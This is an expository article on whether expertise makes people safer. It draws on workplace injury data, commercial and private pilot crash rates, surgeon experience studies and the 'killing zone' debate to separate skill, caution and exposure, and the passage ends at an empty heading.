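# Expertise, skill and risk-taking: whether growing competence brings growing caution

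## How skill, caution and exposure combine in an accident rate

Accident researchers in workplace safety, aviation, road traffic and mountain sports have long asked whether people who get better at a dangerous activity also get safer at it. Practice lowers the chance of a mistake on any given task, but many of the people who die in climbing, cave diving and BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings) are experts, and some experienced Himalayan climbers die on routes that no beginner would try. There is now a similar question about whether more capable AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision) also take more care.

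An expert can be safer on every task and still come to more harm in a year. This is easier to understand if we separate skill, caution and exposure, which people lump together in everyday talk about "experience".

Skill is the ability to complete a given task, so when two people take the same care over it, the more skilled one fails less often. Caution is what a person or an AI agent gives up, whether speed, reward or the task itself, to make harm less likely or less severe. A climber who turns back below the summit because a storm is approaching shows caution, while one whose good technique gets them up and down before it arrives shows skill, since they gave up nothing to be safer. Exposure is how much of the hazardous activity someone does, counted in hours, jumps, climbs or tasks.

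These combine in a product:

**expected harm per year = number of tasks × chance of failure per task × harm per failure**

Exposure is the number of tasks a person does. The chance of failing at a task rises with its difficulty and falls with the person's skill and caution. Caution can also reduce exposure, as when a diver skips a dive, or the harm from a failure, as when a diver carries a spare air supply.

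Road-safety research has used this form for decades. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of people injured in traffic as the product of exposure, accidents per unit of exposure, and injuries per accident. The units cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because a rise in injuries has to come from at least one of the three factors, and the total alone doesn't show which. Nilsson complains that analysts very often calculate the risk but don't publish the exposure figure.

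A hazard with milder consequences can still be the more serious one if it arises often and is likely to cause an accident. Fine (1971), in *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards*, ranked hazards at a US Navy laboratory by multiplying ratings for consequences, exposure and probability. Machine-shop workers taking off their safety glasses near compressed-air hoses scored 300, although the expected result was an eye injury, while pedestrians walking in the road at quitting time scored 37.5 for a possible death. The workers' hazard arose more often (an exposure rating of 10 against 3), but most of the gap came from probability. Fine considered an eye injury quite possible, rating it 6, and a death on the road extremely remote, rating it 0.5. He chose the ratings by judgement, so the scores are useful for little beyond ranking hazards.

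The economics of accident law separates caution from exposure more exactly. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) models a person who chooses a level of care, x, measured in money or effort, and a level of activity, z, the number of times the person does the dangerous thing. An accident that causes harm h has probability p(x), which falls as care rises, so the total cost of care and expected harm is z(x + p(x)h). Courts that apply a negligence rule ask only whether x was high enough. Each trip a driver takes still adds expected harm, but a driver who takes due care every time pays nothing for the accidents that happen, and so in the model drives too much.

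### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each failure does the same harm, so only the number of tasks and the chance of failure vary.

| | Tasks per year | Chance of failure per task | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy tasks | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Expert, the same easy tasks | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Expert, hard tasks | 200 | 1 in 500 | 0.4 |

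If the expert does the same tasks as the novice, skill cuts the expected failures to a tenth. But if the expert gets bored and does 200 hard tasks a year instead, the chance of failure per task rises twentyfold and the number of tasks doubles, so expected failures rise fortyfold, from 0.01 to 0.4. That is four times the novice's expected failures, even though the expert is as skilled as before.

Arguments about whether experts are safe tend to go wrong because some people compare experts and novices on the same task, while others compare them on the tasks each actually does. The expert is ten times safer in the first comparison but less safe in the second, failing once in 500 tasks while the novice fails once in 1,000.

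Whether the expert is safer over a career depends on what the expert does with the skill. Take ten years. Someone who stays a novice throughout can expect 1.0 failures. Someone who spends two years as a novice and then eight as an expert on the same easy tasks can expect 0.28. If those eight years go on hard tasks, the figure is 3.4. (Where a failure kills, nobody lives to have 3.4 of them, and the number only means that surviving the ten years would take a lot of luck.)

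A single year gives weak evidence about any of this, because accidents are rare and random. Nilsson models their number with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. Under this model, the expert with 0.4 expected failures has about a two-in-three chance of having none that year. Most such experts could therefore see a year without failures and conclude that they had the risk under control.

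### Who picks the difficulty

The expert in the example chose the hard tasks. Other tasks are assigned, meaning that somebody else sets their difficulty, as when a dispatcher gives a driver a route. This difference affects what we can infer about a person's character from an accident. A climber's choice of route is some evidence of an appetite for risk, but a surgeon who gets the worst cases because colleagues refer them may have no such appetite.

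Difficulty selection is the tendency of skilled people to end up with harder tasks, whether they choose them or are assigned them. It can make the better performer look worse, as in a well-known case from medicine. In *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, Bonovas and Piovani (2023) describe a comparison of two ways to remove kidney stones, open surgery and a keyhole method. Open surgery succeeded more often with both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Across all patients, however, it succeeded less often (78.0% against 82.6%), a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This happened because about three quarters of the patients with large or multiple stones had open surgery, so its average included most of the hard cases.

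The invented expert is in the same position. If the novice would fail at one hard task in 50, the expert is ten times safer on both easy and hard tasks, yet still has the worse record per task. An analyst can correct for this by comparing tasks of similar difficulty, provided somebody recorded how hard each task was. Kidney stone cases could be sorted by whether the stone was more or less than two centimetres in diameter, but few accident registers hold a comparable measure for a cave or a rock face. *Simpson's paradox* (2014), an article on measuring hospital performance, points out a separate problem in surgery, where some surgeons operate on patients whose cases their colleagues feel are beyond the surgeons' skill.

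### Proportionate caution

Harder tasks need not bring more harm, because added caution can offset the added risk. Proportionate caution rises enough with skill to keep total expected harm from rising as tasks become harder, more numerous or more consequential. Total expected harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the chance of failure and the harm per failure. Each of these may rise or fall, as long as their product is no higher than it was before the person gained the skill.

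For the invented expert, "before" was the novice year, with 0.1 expected failures. There are several ways back to that figure from 0.4:

- take enough extra care on each hard task (more time, more equipment, more turning back) to bring the chance of failure down from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000
- do 50 hard tasks a year and not 200
- keep all 200 at 1 in 500, but arrange things so that each failure does a quarter of the harm

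Some mixture would also work. An expert who is somewhat more careful than the novice, and lowers the chance of failure to 1 in 800, say, still falls well short, at 0.25. Evidence that experts are more cautious than novices therefore does not establish that they are cautious enough to offset the harder tasks.

A low failure rate can come from skill rather than caution. Judging how cautious someone is therefore requires looking at what they give up for safety, such as summits abandoned, dives called off and time spent on checks.

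The definition doesn't cover taking less care over an easy job, where relaxing may be sensible. Shavell's formula has no term for skill, but one is easy to add. Suppose the chance of failure is a/(s·x), where s is skill, x is care and a is a constant, so that doubling either skill or care halves the chance. A person who minimises the cost of care plus expected harm on one task will then set x at √(ah/s), where h is the harm a failure would cause. If that person becomes ten times as skilled, the best level of care on the same task drops to about a third. The chance of failure also drops to about a third, whereas it would have dropped to a tenth if care had stayed the same. Part of the gain in skill has gone into speed or comfort, but expected harm has still fallen.

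Under the same formula, if the harm per failure quadruples and skill stays constant, the best level of care and the expected harm per task both double. So a person who chooses the best level of care can still fall short of proportionate caution, which counts harm but not the benefits of taking the risk. A rescue pilot who flies in worse weather as her skill grows may be right to do so. Proportionate caution can show whether growing skill has brought more harm, but deciding whether that harm was worth it requires a separate judgment.

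### Denominators and survivors

Reports that most of the people killed in a sport were experts are common, but on their own they are no guide to risk. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of people or exposures that produced them. Papadimitriou, writing on road-safety data, defines risk this way, as accidents or casualties divided by a population's exposure over a period. The choice of denominator often depends on what data are available. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, relates casualties to distance travelled, and mentions the number of vehicles or population size as substitutes where travel data do not exist.

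Experts can look safer or less safe than beginners depending on whether deaths are compared by count, per person or per outing. Suppose eight expert climbers and two beginners die in a region over ten years, so that experts look four times worse by count. If the region had 400 experts and 500 beginners, one expert in 50 died and one beginner in 250, and experts look five times worse. But if the experts made 80,000 outings and the beginners 5,000, one expert outing in 10,000 ended in a death, against one beginner outing in 2,500, and experts look four times safer. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct. An expert's family might care about the rate per person, while the rate per outing is a better measure of how well experts climb, though it still mixes easy outings with hard ones. And with so few deaths among beginners, chance could easily have made the number none or four instead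 of two.

A correct rate can mislead in another way when it changes over time. A survivor effect is a change in a group's average risk that occurs because some members have died or left, even though no individual has changed. Suppose 1,000 people take up a sport. Half are steady, with a 1% chance of dying in any year, and half are reckless, with a 10% chance. The average risk in the first year is 5.5%. Ten years later, about 452 of the steady members and 174 of the reckless ones are alive, and the average risk has dropped to 3.5%. A researcher who compared first-year members with ten-year veterans would see what looks like the benefit of experience, even though nobody had learned anything.

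Epidemiologists constantly encounter survival bias, in which a group's average risk changes because some members die or leave. The mortality of people who had been in hospital with COVID-19 fell from 3.17 times that of a comparison group in the first year to 1.29 times in the third. Abu Ahmad and Arbel (2026), in *Survival bias and declining mortality risk in long‐term COVID‐19 studies*, warn that this may reflect the early deaths of the frailest patients rather than any recovery among the rest. People who leave a group can bias its results in the same way. Factory workers who tolerate a hazard best stay longest and build up the most exposure, as *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains, so long service can look harmless or even healthy. In a dangerous sport, the bias may also run the other way. If the careful members quit after their first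 bad scare, those who remain are more reckless on average than the original group. The best protection is to follow everyone from the start, including the people who give up, as *Unstable hours, unequal health* does with workers whose health forces them to cut their hours or stop.

### The candidate explanations

Several explanations for the deaths of experts remain after accounting for denominators and survivor effects. One is risk compensation, in which people become less careful after a change that makes an activity safer and so lose some of the benefit; a stronger claim, risk homeostasis, is that they lose all of it. Experts may also overestimate their ability and attempt tasks beyond their skill, or they may judge their ability correctly and take on harder tasks, or more of them. Under self-selection, people who like danger may be the ones who enter a dangerous activity and stay long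 enough to become expert, in which case skill has not changed their attitude. Experts may also learn the wrong lesson from long experience, if a shortcut that worked a hundred times by luck comes to seem safe. Or experience may make people safer even on the tasks they actually do, and experts may fill the casualty lists because they take part much more often. Risk compensation implies that a person takes less care over the *same* task as skill grows. If experts only take on harder tasks, their care on the old ones should stay the same. Self-selection predicts that future experts were already taking more risks than their fellow beginners in the first season.

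## New workers and veterans doing the same job

Jobs in which the employer sets the task give the clearest test of whether experience makes workers safer, because veterans have less chance to use their skill to take on harder or more frequent work. In these jobs, the risk of an accident falls steeply during the first weeks and then levels off. There are signs from medicine that it may rise again late in a career.

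### The first month

The best figures come from Ontario, where workers' compensation claims record the dates of both hire and injury. *Trial by fire* (Breslin and Smith, 2006) compared rates of claims for time lost from work in 2000. Workers in their first month on the job had four times as many claims per hour worked as those with more than a year on the job, according to a summary by the researchers' employer, the Institute for Work & Health (2009). The ratio was five for men and 3.3 for women. In the second month, the rate was just over half that of the first month but still double the veterans' rate.

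A follow-up by Morassaei, Breslin and colleagues, *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada*, analysed 549,829 claims from 1999 to 2008. It included only people who had made no other claim in the previous two years, to avoid mistaking the effects of old injuries for those of a new job. Workers in their first month had a claim rate 3.21 times that of workers with at least 13 months in the job (margin of error 3.17 to 3.25). Among men, after adjustment for age, occupation, industry and year, the ratio fell from 3.17 in the first month to 1.46 at nine to twelve months. Claim rates fell for everyone over the decade, but the rate for first-month workers stayed well above the rest.

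Both studies divided claims by hours worked, which they estimated from a national labour survey. A correction of this kind is essential because a person three months into a job has had only a quarter of a year to get hurt. *Analysis of the impact of job tenure on workplace injury rates*, from the British safety regulator HSE, corrects for this by multiplying that person's rate by four.

Many of the other numbers are shares of accidents, given without the number of workers at risk. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of safety training for young workers, cites a finding that 67% of accidents in Bhutanese technical institutes happened to people with less than a month's employment. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* cites a figure of 28% for the share of more than 86,000 mining injuries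 that occurred in the first year of employment, but it also mentions early data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in which the injury rate itself was highest in the first three months.

Breslin, Dollack and colleagues (2019), in *Are new workers at elevated risk for work injury?*, reviewed the research published since 1995. Six sound studies compared the risk of acute injuries, such as cuts, burns and falls, in the first year with the risk later on, and four found a higher risk for newcomers. The evidence on strains and other musculoskeletal injuries was limited or insufficient. Similarly, in the Ontario claims, falls and collisions with objects made up a smaller share of injuries as tenure grew, while bodily exertion made up a larger one. Knowing the workplace presumably does more to prevent falls than to prevent back injuries from years of lifting.

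The Institute for Work & Health notes that none of the reviewed studies tried to repeat the comparison between the first month and later years, and none contradicted its result. The well-known claim that new workers face three times the risk therefore rests on data from one province that end in 2008.

### Other reasons why newcomers get hurt

Newcomers differ from veterans in more than experience. They tend to be younger and may get the worst jobs, and people who get injured may leave before they become veterans.

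Age explains little of the gap. Both Ontario studies adjusted for it, and in the 2000 data the effect of age shrank sharply once Breslin and Smith adjusted for job tenure. In the ten-year data, new workers over 25 had higher claim rates than new workers in their teens and early twenties, and those over 45 had the highest first-month risk. In the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers* (2012), Breslin concludes that the main risk factor is being new to a job rather than being young.

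The result for older recruits is odd if general working experience makes people safe, since a 50-year-old in a new job has usually had several others. Some have done the same work before. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013), in *Job tenure and work injuries*, point out that people on a string of short contracts often stay in one industry, or even one company, doing the same work as permanent staff. Perhaps newcomers lack knowledge of the particular site, its machines and its people. But Morassaei and colleagues offer other explanations, including ageing bodies and employers who give older recruits the more hazardous work on the assumption that they know how to do it.

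The whole literature is weakest on that last possibility. The Ontario researchers adjusted only coarsely for the type of work, using three classes of occupation (manual, mixed and non-manual) and two of industry (goods and services). A new labourer who carries sheets of glass and a veteran who packs boxes could both count as manual workers in a goods industry. The workers being compared therefore have only roughly the same job, and Breslin himself says that researchers don't have a good understanding of how much hazard people face when they are new.

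Job content can greatly affect injury risk. In an earlier study of Canadian survey data, Breslin and Smith found that adjusting for occupation and physical effort halved the injury risk of male workers aged 15 to 19 relative to men aged 35 and over. But even if a finer measure of tasks halved the first-month ratio in the later Ontario data, newcomers would still have 1.6 times the veterans' rate.

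Neither Ontario study followed individual workers, so neither could control for people leaving. But departures alone could explain such a fast drop only if the people who left were far more accident-prone than those who stayed. If a fifth of new workers quit after their first month and the rest became no safer, the people who quit must have been six times as accident-prone as those who stayed for the average risk to halve by the second month. A difference that large is hard to believe across a whole workforce, though a smaller one could well explain some of the slower decline over the rest of the year.

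Teaching hospitals come closer to an experiment, because many trainee doctors start or move up on the same date each summer, regardless of which patients are on the wards. *The “July Effect” and Patient Outcomes* (2011) reviews 39 studies of this changeover. The larger and better ones found that more patients died and care became less efficient. Many of the others failed to account for trends over time. Experienced trainees also leave as new ones arrive, so supervision and routines may suffer as well as average skill. Even so, this is good evidence that being new causes harm, at least to patients, even when nobody has selected the newcomers for bad assignments.

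### Commercial pilots

Workers can learn where the dangerous machines are within a month. Commercial pilots' records are more useful for studying longer careers, because pilots log their hours and investigators count the crashes.

*Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 American pilots of commuter airlines and air taxis, aged 45 to 54 at the start, from 1987 to 1997. They flew 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes, or 5.1 per million hours. Pilots who began the study with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57% lower crash risk than those with fewer hours, after adjustment for age. The benefit levelled off beyond 10,000 hours.

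With only 66 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 79%. The study grouped pilots by their hours in 1987, but the average pilot flew about 3,900 hours during the study, so many who started in the least experienced group must have left it. This probably makes the benefit look smaller than it was. Adjusting for age doesn't account for differences in aircraft or routes, and senior pilots may have had the better ones, which could make the benefit look larger.

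Employers schedule most of these flights, though a captain can still refuse to take off. Private pilots choose when and where to fly, so their risk may change differently with experience. Pilots with very long records have also outlasted others who crashed, failed medical examinations or quit. This survivor effect should make them look safer, yet they had no further advantage after 10,000 hours.

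The pilots' crash risk stayed fairly stable as they went from their late forties to their late fifties. Li and colleagues suspect a healthy worker effect, since regular medical examinations keep pilots with failing health from flying. The finding therefore applies to pilots who keep passing the examinations, and is little evidence of how ageing would affect crash risk among those who fail.

### Long careers in medicine

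Years of service are a poor measure of skill where the right way to do the job keeps changing. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care varied with their years in practice or age. In 32, longer-serving or older doctors performed worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they performed worse on some. Only two showed improvement without any decline, two showed performance rising and then falling, and 13 showed no link.

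This tally of studies doesn't show how large the decline was. It is also most one-sided where medical standards had changed. All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that longer-serving or older doctors knew less, but much of what they got wrong was new, so a doctor could do worse without having forgotten anything. Ayanian and colleagues, for instance, found that doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in preventive use of the drug lidocaine, which had been discredited.

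Only seven of the studies measured what happened to patients. Choudhry and colleagues rate the study by Norcini and colleagues the highest of these. It covered 39,007 people in hospital with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had left medical school. The standard error was 0.27%, so the estimate is just under two standard errors from zero and could be due to chance.

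A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, is more favourable to experienced doctors. It reports no clear relation between experience and overall quality of care, but more experienced doctors did better on measures of safety, particularly in surgery.

In surgery, the pattern may depend on how many years of practice count as "experienced". Duclos, Peix and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of experience on performance of individual surgeons in thyroid surgery*, recorded 3,574 thyroid operations by 28 surgeons in five French teaching hospitals. At least six months later, they checked patients for permanent hypoparathyroidism (a lack of the hormone that keeps up blood calcium) and permanent palsy of a nerve that moves the vocal cords.

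| Years in practice | Surgeons | Hypoparathyroidism | Nerve palsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 8 | 13 of 490 (2.7%) | 8 of 331 (2.4%) |
| 2 to 4 | 7 | 23 of 772 (3.0%) | 10 of 588 (1.7%) |
| 5 to 19 | 6 | 3 of 487 (0.6%) | 4 of 493 (0.8%) |
| 20 or more | 7 | 39 of 1,155 (3.4%) | 27 of 945 (2.9%) |

The most senior surgeons did about as badly as the beginners. Adjusted for the patient and the complexity of the case, their odds of causing hypoparathyroidism were 7.6 times those of surgeons with 5 to 19 years of experience, and their odds of causing a nerve palsy were three times as high.

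Harder cases don't seem to explain the senior surgeons' worse results. Complex cases made up 25.9% of their patients in the hypoparathyroidism analysis and 28.3% of other surgeons' patients, though Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of complexity may have missed some unusual cases. Lack of practice is also an unlikely explanation, since surgeons with more years of experience had generally done far more thyroid operations. Duclos and colleagues suggest two possible causes: mental fatigue from repeating one procedure for decades, and administrative duties that distract heads of department.

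The odds ratios are less reliable than their size suggests. The middle group had three cases of hypoparathyroidism, compared with about 15 expected at the other surgeons' rate. Chance variation among patients is unlikely to explain that difference, but the group contained only six surgeons, who may have happened to be good ones. The confidence interval for the odds ratio of 7.6 runs from 1.8 to 32. The study also compared surgeons of different generations at one time rather than following individuals from mid-career to seniority, so the older ones may have trained in worse methods and never declined.

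### Skill or caution

Compensation claims don't record what workers gave up for safety, so they can't show whether people learned to handle a machine or to wait until it stops. In survey data described by the Institute for Work & Health, more than three quarters of Canadian employees in their first year reported no health and safety training, so newcomers could easily have learned neither.

A few findings hint that some of the gain is caution. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* summarises qualitative research in Canada which found that apprentices often skip safety rules to meet production demands unless experienced colleagues show them how to balance the two. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* cites earlier research in which more experienced pilots committed fewer violations, though the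 advantage faded after 10,000 hours. Obeying a rule usually takes extra time, so fewer violations would also count as caution, but the paper mentions the finding only in passing, to justify where it divides its own sample.

Evidence from thyroid surgery suggests the opposite. In *Determinants of operative time in thyroid surgery*, a study of 3,454 operations, surgeons with 5 to 19 years of practice were about 22 minutes faster than the reference time of 86 minutes. Duclos and colleagues found the fewest complications in the same range of experience. If the two groups are comparable, the safest surgeons were also quick, so judging by operating time alone, their safety came from skill. They may still have been cautious in choosing whom to operate on, but records of completed operations leave out the patients they turned away.

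## Whether private pilots are most at risk at middling experience

Private pilots, unlike most commercial ones, are free to use new skill to attempt harder flights. A well-known claim is that their risk rises with experience before it falls. Paul Craig, an American flight instructor and researcher, argued in a 2001 book that private pilots are most at risk between about 50 and 350 hours of flight time, a range he called the killing zone. The book is now in its third edition, and General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026) reports that adding accidents from 2012 to 2023 did not change the range.

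Craig attributes the peak to confidence growing faster than experience. At this stage, pilots feel that they have mastered the aircraft but have dealt with few rare and difficult events, such as an engine failure or unexpected cloud. Inexperience with these events could not produce a peak by itself. If emergencies are equally likely in every hour of flying and pilots get better at handling them, risk should fall from the start. For risk to rise, something else has to grow with experience, such as confidence, the difficulty of the flights or the amount of flying.

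### Counting accidents

Craig supported the claim in 2001 with charts of the number of accidents at each level of experience. Such a chart would have a hump even if every pilot ran the same risk, because far more pilots have 200 hours than 2,000. Flying is expensive, and many people give it up early.

Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), measured how much this matters. (General aviation is civil flying other than airline and charter services.) He studied pilots with an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud by instruments alone. He charted the number of pilots at each level of total flight hours, separately for the 832 who had a serious or fatal accident between 2003 and 2007 and the 27,528 who had none. The two charts had almost the same shape, with a correlation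 of .845. Squaring this correlation, Knecht attributes roughly 71% of the hump to the number of pilots at each level. Some of the other 29% is due to chance rather than extra risk.

Even in the raw counts, which are not accident rates, many fatal accidents fall outside the range of 50 to 350 hours. In *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours*, Knecht (2012) found a median of 340 hours among 1,823 pilots without an instrument rating who were in fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000, so about half were at or beyond the top of Craig's range. The median for instrument-rated pilots was 1,135 hours. An unsigned online analysis, *Risk by experience*, lists 3,001 fatal accidents since 2008, of which only 567 (19%) involved pilots with 50 to 350 hours.

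Craig (2026), in *The Killing Zone*, again plots the number of accidents among private pilots, this time in blocks of 50 flight hours for 2012 to 2021. He acknowledges that there should be fewer accidents at higher hours simply because fewer private pilots have flown that many. But the notes to an interview with him, Midlife Pilot Podcast's *The Killing Zone Returns* (2026), mention 12,406 accidents and "significantly higher accident rates" in the zone, and a chart of accident counts can't show that the rates are higher.

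### Knecht's accident rates

Knecht's remedy was to divide the accidents by the number of pilots. His sample had 67,687 pilots, of whom 1,868 had a serious or fatal accident in the 4.65 years from January 2003 to August 2007. He worked as follows:

1. He sorted the pilots by total flight hours into bins 100 hours wide. He left out student pilots, so the first bin runs from 45 to 100 hours.
2. In each bin, he divided the number of pilots who had an accident by the number of all pilots, with or without one.
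3. He divided the result by 4.65 to get a yearly rate.
4. He gave more weight to bins with more reliable rates, which mostly meant those with many pilots. At high hours a bin might hold only one or two people, so that a single accident produced an alarming rate.
5. He fitted a smooth curve to the weighted rates, separately for pilots with and without an instrument rating.

The curve has the form

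**yearly rate = b + A × g(ln x − δ)**

where x is total flight hours and g is the gamma density, a standard single-humped curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The constant b is the risk that remains however experienced the pilot is, A sets the height of the hump, and δ moves it left or right. Taking the logarithm of the hours stretches the right-hand side, so the fitted risk falls more slowly than it rose.

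The fit was moderately good, with Knecht's weighted measure at .654 for pilots without an instrument rating and .775 for those with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 250.5 hours, the median for pilots without the rating, the curve gives .0068, which he interprets as about a 1 in 150 chance of a serious or fatal accident per 100 hours flown.

Putting other values into his two formulas gives the following yearly accidents per 1,000 pilots:

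| Total flight hours | No instrument rating | Instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The hump peaks where ln x = δ + (α − 1)β. For pilots without an instrument rating, this is 0.3648 + 63.38 × 0.0924 = 6.22, which corresponds to about 500 hours. For instrument-rated pilots, the peak is at about 830 hours. Both peaks are well outside Craig's range. Knecht concludes that a killing zone seems to exist but may be far broader than Craig thought, with relatively high risk continuing well past 2,000 hours.

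Knecht calls this conclusion tentative, and the peak is its least certain part. Because few pilots had high total hours, he considers the predictions fairly reliable only from about 45 to 250 hours for pilots without the rating, and up to about 500 hours for those with it. Both peaks lie beyond these limits. The data are therefore good evidence that the yearly rate climbs after a pilot gets a licence, but weak evidence about where it stops climbing. Knecht also did not compare his curve with one that rises and then stays level.

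### Hours flown in a year

A more serious problem with reading the curve as risk per hour is that it shows a yearly accident rate per pilot. Knecht divides accidents by pilots and years, though he argues that bins of equal width control for exposure. The yearly rate equals the rate per 100 hours only for a pilot who flies 100 hours a year. Knecht admits that the method assumes all pilots fly the same amount each year, and that this is false for any given pilot.

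His own totals show how much the assumption can matter. Each year, about 6.3 in 1,000 instrument-rated pilots had an accident, against 5.7 in 1,000 of the others, so the rating appears to do no good. But the instrument-rated pilots flew about 275 hours a year each and the others about 67. Per hour flown, the instrument-rated pilots had 3.7 times fewer accidents. (Some of those hours were probably paid commercial flying, which is safer, and Knecht's 2012 report warns that pilots' totals include it.)

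The sample makes this worse because it contains only pilots licensed after 1995. Anyone who had 2,000 hours by 2007 must have averaged roughly 160 hours a year, unless they had flown a lot before getting the licence. Pilots with 100 hours could have flown very few hours a year. *Estimated Accident Risk for BasicMed vs. Medically Certified U.S. Pilots* (Mills and Greenhaw, 2021) gives a median of 30 hours a year for pilots who hold the third-class medical certificate, the lowest of the FAA's three grades.

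If the 100-hour pilots without an instrument rating flew 30 hours a year and the 2,000-hour pilots flew 160, the yearly rates of 2.9 and 4.0 per 1,000 would equal about 9.5 and 2.5 per 1,000 for every 100 hours flown. The novices would then be nearly four times as likely to crash per hour. Any peak in between would depend on how much the 500-hour pilots flew. At 100 hours a year, their risk per hour would be the same as the novices', and at 50 it would be double. Knecht's results are therefore compatible with a risk per hour that never rises with experience.

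Estimates of each pilot's yearly hours would be a better denominator. Mills and Greenhaw made such estimates from the recent flying that American pilots report on medical forms. They left out pilots with the higher grades of certificate, because those pilots' hours include a lot of commercial flying. They wanted to compare pilots under two sets of medical rules, but somebody could use the same method to calculate accidents per hour at each level of experience. National statistics can't replace these estimates because, according to *Risk by experience*, their hours come from an FAA survey of aircraft rather than pilots, which can't show how many hours beginners flew.

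The yearly rate per pilot is still useful because proportionate caution concerns total expected harm, including the effect of flying more. Among pilots without an instrument rating, Knecht's rate more than doubles between 100 and 250 hours, within the range he trusts. These pilots presumably became better at handling an aircraft. If the figures are right, they fell short of proportionate caution, even if each hour of flying became safer.

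### Supervision and new privileges

In the third edition, Craig also suggests that new private pilots have so many accidents because they no longer have an instructor to stop them. A student in the United States may fly alone only with an instructor's written approval, and the instructor can call off the flight. Craig counted 661 accidents among students flying solo from 2012 to 2021, or one for every 243 students. Private pilots with under 1,000 hours had 3,588, or one for every 46 private pilots. He calls this a "raw numbers comparison" and believes the difference is due to the instructors.

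Craig's comparison is too rough to settle the matter. He divides ten years of accidents by the average number of pilots in a year, which makes both rates ten times too high but doesn't change the fivefold gap between them. A larger problem is that he counts all students but only their solo accidents, although students do much of their flying with an instructor on board. Some of those students may also have stopped flying, because student certificates issued since 2016 have no expiry date. These problems would make students look safer than they are, but another error does the same for private pilots. Craig leaves out accidents involving private pilots with more than 1,000 hours, while apparently still including those pilots in the total he divides by.

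Student pilots who evade supervision seem to do badly. Craig found five accidents in which a student was illegally carrying a passenger. Four were fatal, compared with 6.2% of solo accidents. But nobody knows how many illegal passenger flights ended safely. Students who ignore the rule on passengers may also ignore others, so the deaths could reflect a tendency to break rules as much as the lack of an instructor.

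Losing the instructor cannot easily explain the climb in Knecht's curve. His sample excludes students, so everyone in it could already fly without an instructor's approval. If the loss of supervision were the only cause, their risk should have jumped when they got their licence, at about 65 hours on average, and then declined as they learned. Instead, the yearly rate rises for at least another couple of hundred hours. A pilot flying 67 hours a year would take more than six years to get from 65 hours to the fitted peak at 500.

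Difficulty selection could make risk rise for longer, because pilots gain and use new privileges gradually. A licence allows them to carry passengers. Many then start making longer trips, fly at night more often, or train for the instrument rating, which allows them to fly in bad weather. The accidents suggest that the type of flying changes. Most of the students' solo accidents happened during take-off or landing, and the most common cause was a hard landing. Among private pilots with under 1,000 hours, 14.3% of accidents were fatal, more than twice the students' share.

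The later peak for instrument-rated pilots would also fit this explanation if the rating exposes them to new hazards at several hundred hours. But their median experience was 823.5 hours, so the later peak may only reflect where most of the data were.

### Business and recreational flying

Business flights help test whether new privileges raise the risk, because they tend to involve the conditions in which those privileges allow pilots to fly. A pilot with a meeting to attend has a reason to fly at night or in poor weather, while someone flying for pleasure can wait for daylight and good weather. Burgess, Boyd and Boyd (2018), in *Fatal General Aviation Accidents in Furtherance of Business (1996–2015)*, expected this pressure to make business flying more dangerous. They compared accidents in small single-engine aircraft and excluded those in which a hired professional was flying.

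Burgess and colleagues were surprised to find that the fatal accident rate in business flying was between a third and a sixth of the rate in recreational flying, depending on the period. From 1996 to 2000, business flights had 3.4 fatal accidents per million hours and recreational flights had 10.1. These are rates per hour flown, so they avoid the main weakness of Knecht's curve. Burgess and colleagues doubt that pilots exaggerated their business hours in the FAA survey, since insurers charge more for aircraft used on business.

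However, one third of the business accidents were fatal, compared with 22% of the recreational ones. The conditions that worried Burgess and colleagues do seem to matter. Of 40 business accidents in poor visibility, 29 were fatal, compared with 53 of 210 in good visibility. Accidents in darkness and over longer distances were also more often fatal. Still, business pilots had so many fewer accidents per hour that the lower frequency more than made up for the greater severity.

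Harder conditions therefore don't have to bring a higher death rate. Burgess and colleagues suggest that experience and training explain the gap. Pilots in fatal business accidents had a median of 1,008 flight hours, compared with 511 for those in fatal recreational accidents, and 73% had an instrument rating, compared with 51%. But these figures cover only pilots who crashed, so they share the flaw in Craig's charts. Without knowing the experience of business pilots who didn't crash, we can't tell how much of the gap experience explains. Business pilots may also fly more regularly and stay in better practice, or spend less time on low-level sightseeing.

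The comparison does count against any simple rule that total hours determine a pilot's risk. A pilot with 1,000 hours and an instrument rating is close to the peak of Knecht's curve, and many of the pilots in the business accidents roughly fit this description. Yet business flying was much safer per hour than flying for pleasure. The kind of flying pilots do may matter at least as much as their total hours.

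### Overconfidence and dropouts

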